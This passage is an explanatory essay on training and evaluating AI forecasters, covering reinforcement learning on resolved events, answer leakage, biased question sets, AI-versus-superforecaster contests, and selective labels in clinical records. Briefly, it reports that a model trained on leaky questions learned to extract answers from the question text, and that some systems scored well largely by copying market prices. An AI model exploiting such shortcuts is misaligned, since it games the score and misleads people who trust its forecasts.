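The first of the four systems came earlier that year, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. Some of the same researchers then generated all their training questions from news (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, also trains the model to search for its own evidence.

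| System | Training questions | Base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, May 2025 | 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, then about 100,000 generated ones as well | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Brier score |
| OpenForecaster, December 2025 | 52,183 questions written from news, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | Qwen3-8B | Correctness and Brier score (Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions) |
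| Future-as-Label, January 2026 | 5,120 yes-or-no questions written from news | Qwen3-32B | Log score |
| AlphaBet, October 2026 | 1,028 Polymarket events, asked at several dates to give 3,965 forecasting tasks | GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score |

The final versions of all four avoid GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. In the 2025 Polymarket study, 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale when training included this division, compared with 8% when it didn't.

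Three of the systems report ordinary Brier scores, where lower is better. The table compares them with a blind guess that gives every option the same probability:

| Test | Blind guess | Before training | After training | Improvement on the blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025): 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 14%, then 24% |
| Future-as-Label: 293 Metaculus questions | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 1%, then 28% |
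| Future-as-Label: 500 generated questions | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 3%, then 21% |
| AlphaBet: Forecast-Dojo, 230 events | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 | 5%, then 19% |
| AlphaBet: FutureX, 343 questions | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 | 10%, then 22% |

AlphaBet's scores are higher because most of its test questions have more than two possible answers. The multi-outcome Brier score adds up the squared errors on every option, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is exactly double the usual Brier score, and giving four options 25% each scores 0.75. The percentages in the last column adjust for this, but they can't be used to rank the systems because some question sets are harder than others.

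Future-as-Label's large gain is partly due to a weak starting model. The untrained Qwen3-32B did little better than forecasting 50% every time, and training reduced its ECE on the Metaculus questions from 22 points to 10. In the 2025 Polymarket study, ECE fell from 9 points to 6. That study's trained score of 0.190 combines seven forecasts per question, while the untrained score uses one, but a second trained version without this advantage scored 0.192.

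OpenForecaster's results are on a reversed scale, where a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast made with zero confidence scores 0 whether or not the answer is right. In a smaller run, training on 20,000 news questions raised Qwen3-8B's score from −0.009 to 0.086 and its accuracy from 19% to 22%. The full system outscored GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size, on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

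### Evidence not found and evidence badly weighed

AlphaBet's model works in Forecast-Dojo (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training environment with 18.8 million news articles. A search returns only articles dated on or before the day of the forecast. The model chooses its own searches, reads articles and runs calculations before it answers. It can therefore make a bad forecast because it missed useful evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it found.

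Suppose the archive contains a regulator's report on every merger. Half the reports are favorable, and 90% of those mergers go through. The other half are unfavorable, and 50% of those go through. A model that reads the report can say 90% or 50%, but one that misses it can do no better than 70%. On the yes-or-no scale, the errors are:

| Forecaster | Unavoidable error | Evidence not found | Evidence badly weighed | Brier score |
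|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and says 90% or 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Misses the report and says 70% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Misses the report and says 95% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The first two rows have the same scores as Ben and Ana in the rain example, with the report replacing Ben's knowledge of the weather. Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, the avoidable error under any proper score splits into these two parts, provided no later information leaks in. The reward doesn't separate them, so a higher score could come from better searching, better weighing or both.

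To tell them apart, the AlphaBet researchers swapped the evidence. They saved the articles that the untrained GLM-4.5-Air and AlphaBet had each found for the same questions and dates. Four models then made forecasts from the saved articles without searching further. They also made forecasts with no articles at all:

| Model making the forecast | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
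|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every model, including the two outside ones, did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. But AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, a gap roughly four times as large, so training mostly improved how AlphaBet weighed the articles.

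More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than a blind guess, and AlphaBet scored 0.765, about the same as one. A well-calibrated forecaster would not do worse than a blind guess on average. Much of the improvement in weighing may therefore come from a general correction of overconfidence, and a smaller part from reading the evidence better.

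Asking about the same event at several dates also helped. A version trained on the same 1,028 events, but with only one date per event, scored 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo, compared with 0.626 for the full system (lower is better). The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

Learning to weigh supplied evidence didn't reliably help a model that had to find its own. The AlphaBet researchers also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies fixed passages. Its score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, where it searched and read less than the untrained model. The scoring may also have put it at a disadvantage, because OpenForecaster's method gives a probability for only one answer and the researchers had to divide the rest equally among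 the other options.

### How later information gets in

All of this depends on keeping the answer from the model. The most obvious leak is in the question. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and it got worse at forecasting. Another copy, trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, got better. The first copy had probably learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help with real forecasts.

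The archive can also leak later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched the web for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages from before October 2024. One result was dated January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Stored copies of articles prevent this kind of leak because they don't change, but the search program can still rank them using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

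The model may also have learned the outcome in pretraining. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable, and that only a model's release date firmly limits what it could have learned. AlphaBet's training forecasts start in August 2025, the month after GLM-4.5-Air came out. Future-as-Label's training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, before Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Qwen3's poor scores before forecast training suggest that it had learned few of the test outcomes, though some outcomes it had already learned could still have affected the training.

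Even a faint leak can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome, which multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². If an honest forecast is 60% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, reduces the score by 0.12, to 0.04. That reduction is three quarters of what knowing the answer would give. The improvement is largest for surprising outcomes, where the honest error is large, so using a leak in training would earn the most extra reward on those questions.

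Leaks are also hard to detect from scores alone. The usual check is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because their background knowledge was more current for those questions. Zhang and Stadie also used better methods, which compare scores just before and after the cutoff or use a second model known not to have seen the answers. They found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

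### Many questions, one election

A large training set can contain few independent events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting in September 2024, when many questions about 2025 depend on who wins the US presidential election. In the extreme case, 100 yes-or-no questions depend entirely on the winner, and each candidate has a 50% chance. Answering 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins, where lower is better. Answering as if one candidate were certain to win has a 50% chance of a perfect score of 0, even though its average score is worse, at 0.5.

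The training data records only the candidate who actually won. If some of the model's attempts bet on that candidate, they earn a reward on all 100 questions. A proper score favors honest probabilities on average over many independent events, but these 100 questions amount to a single event. AlphaBet's 3,965 tasks likewise rest on only 1,028 outcomes, and fewer independent ones if several events depended on the same war or election.

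The same problem affects AlphaBet's results, because its margins of error account for several forecasts about one event but not for several events with a common cause. Both of its tests cover March to May 2026, so an unusual spring could have helped or hurt it on many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

Related events can also give away each other's outcomes. A model that has already trained on a question about who won an election has a strong clue to who won the earlier primary. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained on their 2025 questions only once, in date order, because a model that saw them again after learning the outcomes overfitted badly. Chandak and colleagues trained on theirs five times and noticed no real difference between date order and random order, so the risk may depend on the questions.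 A drawback of date order is that the model has always just learned what happened shortly before, so it mainly practises short-range forecasting.

### Questions that resolve cleanly and soon

A model can be trained only on questions whose answers are known, and this can bias the training data. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had resolved by early 2024. Such a question can resolve early only as a yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2036. Suppose 30 of 100 such events will happen by their deadlines, five of them in the first two years. A developer who collects the resolved questions after two years gets five yeses and no noes. A model trained on them would learn to predict 100%, when the right average is 30%. The remedy is to use only questions whose deadlines have passed, as Turtel and colleagues did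 for their 2025 test set.

Questions written from news have a similar bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One question in another research group's set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Asking for a name instead of a yes or no helps, but the question can still reveal part of what happened. The Ukraine question reveals that parliament will confirm a new prime minister by mid-July, which a reader of June's newspapers might not have expected.

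Betting sites have biases too. *OpenForecaster*, a post by the system's developers, reports that 81% of the questions in one popular forecasting test were about sports. Forecast-Dojo's stricter selection rules require active betting, enough news coverage and a lifetime of more than a week, and they exclude events whose outcome bettors already considered nearly certain. These rules make the questions useful for training but leave out obscure events, about which a forecaster would have the least information.

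The training questions also have time horizons much shorter than months. Half of AlphaBet's training forecasts were for events that closed within about eight days, and Future-as-Label's horizons ranged from days to several weeks. The method can handle events that take months, but most training so far has used events that were close to resolving.

### What the method leaves wicked

Training on past events removes the wait for outcomes and supplies thousands of scored forecasts, far more feedback than Tetlock's pundits had. The model's forecasts can't influence events that are already over, whereas the typhoid physician infected his patients by touching them. The feedback on such questions is close to what a weather forecaster gets.

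The feedback is still selective. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the learning setting lacks cases that the target setting contains, such as events that no newspaper covered and disputes that never reached a clear result. Future-as-Label discards any question its checking model can't settle with high confidence. A model trained this way may be well calibrated on questions with clear answers but badly calibrated on the rest, and a test that applies the same filter wouldn't reveal the problem.

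The world also changes after training. In Chandak and colleagues' test, the scores of both trained and untrained models declined from May to August 2025, though the trained models stayed ahead throughout. Fresh news can help a model keep up, but it may not correct what the model learned under the old conditions. If mergers used to go through 70% of the time and a stricter regulator reduces that to 50%, a model that still predicts 70% adds 0.04 to its Brier score until someone retrains it. The outcomes needed for retraining take months to arrive.

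For the same reason, the method can't provide scored practice on very long-range forecasts. A training question can span at most the time between the end of the model's knowledge and the present. AlphaBet's training period was seven months. For questions that resolve as late as 2028, Chandak and colleagues could only check whether OpenForecaster's probabilities were consistent with one another. After training, contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but the probabilities for an event and its opposite were less consistent. To score practice forecasts ten years ahead, a developer would need a model that knew nothing of the past ten years. Zhang and Stadie describe the same obstacle in testing, where a model old enough to be free of leaks would be too outdated to represent a current one.

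## Do AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters?

A model tested on past events may have already seen the answers. Live contests avoid this problem because everyone submits forecasts before the outcome exists. Two such contests regularly compare AI systems with elite human forecasters, and in 2026 the best systems roughly caught up with the humans in both. The evidence doesn't yet support a stronger claim, and some systems may have done well partly by reading other people's forecasts.

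### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from public statistics using fixed templates. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given month than its average over the previous year. The other half are "market questions" from betting and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. For market questions, entrants in the main competition also see the site's probability, which ForecastBench calls the market price.

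Scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. Ben's rain forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.17, would get 59. In September, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported that superforecasters had 68.9, the best AI system had 68.8, and ordinary people averaged 62.8. General-purpose language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61.

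In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi AI's, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions, because they often concern novel, one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates.

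On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. But early rankings can change quickly. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in that table in March, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* found only one still there in mid-April, after more questions had resolved.

The institute cautioned that the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the current systems answered different questions, and that the statistical method used to compare them becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford said in September that it was gathering more human forecasts. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

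### What "no significant difference" means

For Cassi's system, the institute reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are well above 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

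A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that there were too few questions to tell them apart. The contests that Metaculus runs between AI bots and professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, show the difference. In each contest, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the combined forecasts of about ten Pros. The bot team's score on a question is

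100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pros' probability for it).

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts the average scores into probabilities, for a yes-or-no question on which the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%:

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
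|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

The difference between the teams was also not significant at the end of 2024, when the interval just included zero. Nobody concluded that the bots had caught up, because the interval also included the bots trailing by almost 19 points. The spring 2026 interval is much narrower. It includes a modest lead for the Pros and a small one for the bots, but excludes a gap close to that of a year earlier. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish that the teams were equal.

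The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. Its two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies the rough interval in the table. That interval is wider than the spring one, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the two teams are close, even though the score is closer to zero. Wilson found that the change since spring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The evidence for improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much stronger, because those two intervals are far apart.

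The Pros still did better in other comparisons. In spring they outscored the bots on 64% of questions, although the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that season, and four did in summer. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, so the near-parity applies more to the combined bot team than to any one bot.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Both contests can reasonably be read as showing that AI equals top humans, but not that it beats them, because neither has shown a statistically significant lead for AI.

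### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the ForecastBench claim came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked against other evidence. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) first objects that the human side of the comparison has not been updated since 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.

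*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that the 39 superforecasters made only one set of forecasts, on July 21, 2024. To compare them with later systems, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price used as a forecast. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market prices 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.022 on much later questions.

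This assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better against the market when the price is near 50%, so a different mix of questions could have favored one side. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' score, but the correction can't show whether the markets have become harder to beat. If they have, the institute's method understates the AI systems' progress. The other weakness is the small sample, since those 57 questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall score.

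Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight forecasters on each. The company normally assigns at least 16 and lets them discuss and revise their forecasts. Teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's trials, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can achieve.

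Both objections are weaker when applied to Metaculus's contests. The Pros made new forecasts each season, had three days for each question, and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots had a slight timing advantage because they forecast during the last hour and a half of the Pros' three days. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests in its favor, saying that the Pros had won every one "by a large margin". That description fitted most of the results up to mid-2025, but in September Metaculus published the spring 2026 result, which showed that the Pros' lead had almost disappeared.

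The third complaint is that many of the questions are too easy or too routine. Good Judgment points out that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require a sports database more than insight into world affairs. Dominus's data partly supports the complaint, since the price on half of the market questions was within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders considered the outcome almost settled. Metaculus sets its own questions, including harder ones with numerical answers or several possible outcomes, but these also resolve within months.

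Parity on such questions is weak evidence of parity on the problems Good Judgment's clients bring, where data is scarce and conditions are changing. But that doesn't mean superforecasters still lead on those problems. Good Judgment says that language models haven't equaled its superforecasters in client work, but it concedes that the sample is small, and it gives no scores.

### Are the systems copying the market?

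The most damaging charge is that AI systems score well on market questions by repeating the market price, and at least one did. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute's own analysis (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025), found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. It was then the top AI model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

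A proper scoring rule doesn't discourage a model from repeating market prices, because those prices are usually accurate and repeating them scores well. But the model can't rely on them for questions that no market covers, which include most questions that matter to a business or a family. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the test contains a cue, the market price, that the target setting lacks.

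The institute runs its own models with and without the price on identical questions, which shows how much the cue is worth. The table combines those results with Dominus's calculation of what a pure copier would score:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt, which is ten days old | 70.9 |
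| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the institute's models did barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they improved by more than 16 points, but they would have done even better by repeating the price unchanged. These models had only basic prompts and couldn't search for news, so their results don't show how well the leading systems could forecast without a market.

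Copying the market price can't explain the score of Cassi's system, because even a system that copied the latest price would score only 72.3. Cassi's system must add something to the price. Good Judgment suggests that leading systems may be combining prices from several markets, and nobody outside the companies can rule that out. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

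Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, and 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. This standard is slightly harsh because ForecastBench compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, while the prompts contained an older price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt could therefore count as worse than the market.

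Correcting for multiple tests matters because some entries will look good by luck. Dominus calculates that about two of the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market would appear to beat it even if none had a real advantage. Two entries did appear to beat it, the superforecasters and Cassi's system. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. Tested alone, the superforecasters' result has a p-value of 0.017 and Cassi's has a p-value of 0.004.

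This argument works better for the superforecasters because they were the human standard from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it had topped the market rankings, and many of the same questions would have counted in August, so a lucky run that brought the system to the institute's attention would also have lowered its p-value. Testing on new questions would settle the matter, as would a version of the contest that withheld prices from both humans and machines.

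In one highly ranked anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a point of a market price, but this is weak evidence that they were copied. When the market price implies a 1% chance of an event, for example, a good forecaster working independently will often arrive at nearly the same number.

### The interest-rate test

The *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which have a liquid market and a long record. According to Good Judgment's account, the test used decisions from November 2024 onward, with precautions to keep the AI from knowing the outcomes. The AI did about as well as the market. Harford, who writes for the newspaper, also reports that AI systems match the market on rate decisions.

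The AI's written reasoning suggests why. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations, and before the September 2025 meeting, it listed two of them as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. The written reasoning is better evidence than a correlation that the AI depended on the market, though a model's written reasons don't always match how it reached its answer.

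Superforecasters have reportedly done better. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and just below 90% for the AI.

That example is weak evidence, because one success can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. The Federal Reserve schedules eight rate decisions a year, so the AI test can have covered only about 14, all from one period of monetary policy. The test supports the view that this system followed the market, but it doesn't establish whether AI forecasters in general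 lack the judgment to depart from it.

### Training or scaffolding?

Most of the leading systems add scaffolding to general-purpose models. Scaffolding is software that runs searches, queries several models and combines their answers. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring contest for bots, runs several research services in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in that contest.

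Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which provide a baseline for judging how much more elaborate scaffolding (the searches, prompts and other steps built around a model) helps. Each does one search, gives a model a prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five forecasts. The best of these bots placed 2nd out of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after the autumn contest and concluded that scaffolding makes much more difference once everyone has access to the strongest models.

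OpenAI's o3 was the model in the simple bot that placed second in 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots on the same questions, nearly all with the same simple prompt. The o3 bot came fourth, less than 3 points behind the leader, a GPT-5.1 bot, on a scale comparable to the team scores above. By then, the bot team's deficit against the Pros had shrunk by almost 19 points. This suggests that changing the model inside a simple bot explains only a small part of the gain. The evidence is inconclusive because the questions changed between seasons, and most of the top developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey were using GPT-5.4, which was newer than GPT-5.1.

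Better models also clearly contribute. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, and the version that put more effort into reasoning before it answered scored higher in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 256 tries, although the pairs weren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with more reasoning. Developers teach models to reason at length largely through outcome-based training on math and code, so training on outcomes probably helped the forecasters indirectly, even those that weren't trained on forecasts.

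Combining forecasts helps up to a point, but a weak forecaster contributes errors as well as information. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better against the Pros than the best bot alone, but larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

Contest results are weak evidence about whether training on resolved events teaches a model judgment, because they measure complete systems. Torchcast, for example, combines some models it trained itself with commercial models and a private system of agents, so its ForecastBench ranking can't be used to tell how much the training added. The controlled comparisons in the last section, where Ye and colleagues gave trained and untrained models the same articles, are much better evidence. According to Alexander, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the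 specialized forecasters, which would make the specialists' additions worth roughly half a year of general progress.

### Can analysis replace judgment?

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, has changed his mind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, still thinks that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, because models lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living in the world. But he now thinks this matters less than he once did. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed evidence.

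De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he too has an interest in the outcome, but he gives concrete examples. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs on the Ethiopian election board's site. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A human could do either, but few would go to that trouble for one question among fifty.

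Under the definition used here, a good probability counts equally whether it comes from intuition or exhaustive analysis. But the contests test only part of that definition. They combine calibration and discrimination in one accuracy score, so two forecasters with equal scores could differ in calibration. They don't test for sycophancy, because the questions are neutrally worded and nobody tells the bots which answer they hope for.

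The case for analysis is weaker on unfamiliar questions, because research can't find a base rate for something that has never happened. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch argues that machines are backward-looking by definition, and that people will keep an advantage where data is scarce and conditions are changing. But people's forecasts also rest on the past, and so far both groups have failed on AI progress, the clearest case of rapid change. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. That miss alone would prove little, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are a sign of poor calibration. An AI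 system could therefore match the best human forecasters on this subject and still give unreliable probabilities.

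## Can a model learn clinical judgment from patient records and doctors' ratings?

Developers can use hospital records for outcome-based training without waiting for outcomes, because the records already link patients' symptoms and test results to what happened afterwards, sometimes for millions of people. But doctors' decisions about whom to test and how to treat patients determined which outcomes the records contain. Developers can also ask doctors to rate a model's answers, which works only as far as doctors can recognize good judgment.

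### Patients nobody tested

Often no one knows whether a patient had a blood clot in the lung unless a doctor ordered a scan, whereas an election has a result whatever forecasters predicted. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this kind of missing data the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the usual example, that court records show whether a defendant missed a court date only if a judge had released them before trial.

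Suppose a thousand patients have identical records, including the same age and mild chest pain. A hundred of them look ill in a way that nobody writes down, and doctors scan only those.

| Patients | Number | Actual clots | Clots in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill, scanned | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Look well, not scanned | 900 | 9 | 0 |

A model trained on the scanned patients learns that 30% of people with this record have a clot. It would pass any calibration test on scanned patients, but the true rate for all 1,000 is 3.9%. Developers might instead count everyone without a scan as healthy. The model then learns a rate of 3%, which is closer but still too low because nine of those patients had clots. The error would be larger for any group that doctors tend not to scan, because more of its clots would go unrecorded.

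From the records alone, the true rate could be anything from 3% to 93%, because anywhere from none to all of the 900 unscanned patients could have had clots. A common assumption is that scanned and unscanned patients with the same record have the same risk. In this example, that assumption gives a rate of 30%, which is badly wrong because the doctors saw more than they wrote down.

Recent work hasn't removed this obstacle. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can derive only a range of possible answers when decision-makers see things the record omits. It gets a single answer only by assuming that the record contains everything relevant and that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. The second assumption is rarely reasonable, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because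 the people experts find easiest to rule out never enter the data.

A hospital could find out whether its doctors miss clots by scanning some of the patients they would have sent away. This is expensive when the disease is rare. Scanning 300 of the 900 patients who look well would find about three clots.

### When treatment hides the danger

The best-known example of treatment distorting a record concerns pneumonia. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that models trained on hospital data had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma survived more often because doctors knew asthma put them in particular danger and sent them to intensive care.

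With invented numbers, the records might look like this:

| Patients with pneumonia | Risk of death without intensive care | Care they received | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | Intensive | 6% |
| Without asthma | 10% | Ordinary | 10% |

A model that gives patients with asthma a 6% risk of death is perfectly calibrated to these records. Suppose a hospital uses it to decide who can safely go home, and discharges everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. Deaths among patients with asthma would rise from 60 to 200 per 1,000, because the model learned the risk for patients who get the usual care, while the hospital needed the risk for patients who are sent home.

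A language model has learned from medical textbooks, so it may at first recognize that asthma raises the risk and forecast a 20% chance of death. Training on these records would penalize that forecast. When 6% of patients die, a forecast of 20% has an average Brier score about 0.02 worse than a forecast of 6%. In this case, a proper scoring rule would train the model to drop a correct warning about asthma.

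Developers could state the treatment in each question, so the model learns separate risks for intensive and ordinary care. But if every patient with asthma went to intensive care, there are no records of asthma patients in ordinary care to learn from. If a few stayed on an ordinary ward, doctors probably kept only the mildest cases there, and those patients' survival would make ordinary care look safer than it is.

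Caruana's team favored models whose rules doctors could read, so that a doctor could spot the asthma rule and remove it. This works when someone already knows the rule is wrong, but it helps less with a pattern that no doctor has thought about. A large language model also has no short list of rules to read.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

In the asthma example, the mistake would eventually show up in the hospital's figures, because patients with a forecast of 6% would start dying at a rate of 20%. But some harmful models keep scoring well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds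 a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiation.

The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so these are invented:

| | Fast-growing tumors | Slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of six-month survival | 40% | 70% |
| Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 40% | 70% |
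| Survival when the model decides who gets it | 25% | 70% |

The new policy kills 15 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors within six months and helps nobody live longer, yet the model's discrimination improves. If the two groups are the same size and each patient who survives is compared with each who dies, the survivor has the higher forecast in 65% of pairs before the change and 73% after it, counting ties as half. Anyone who monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

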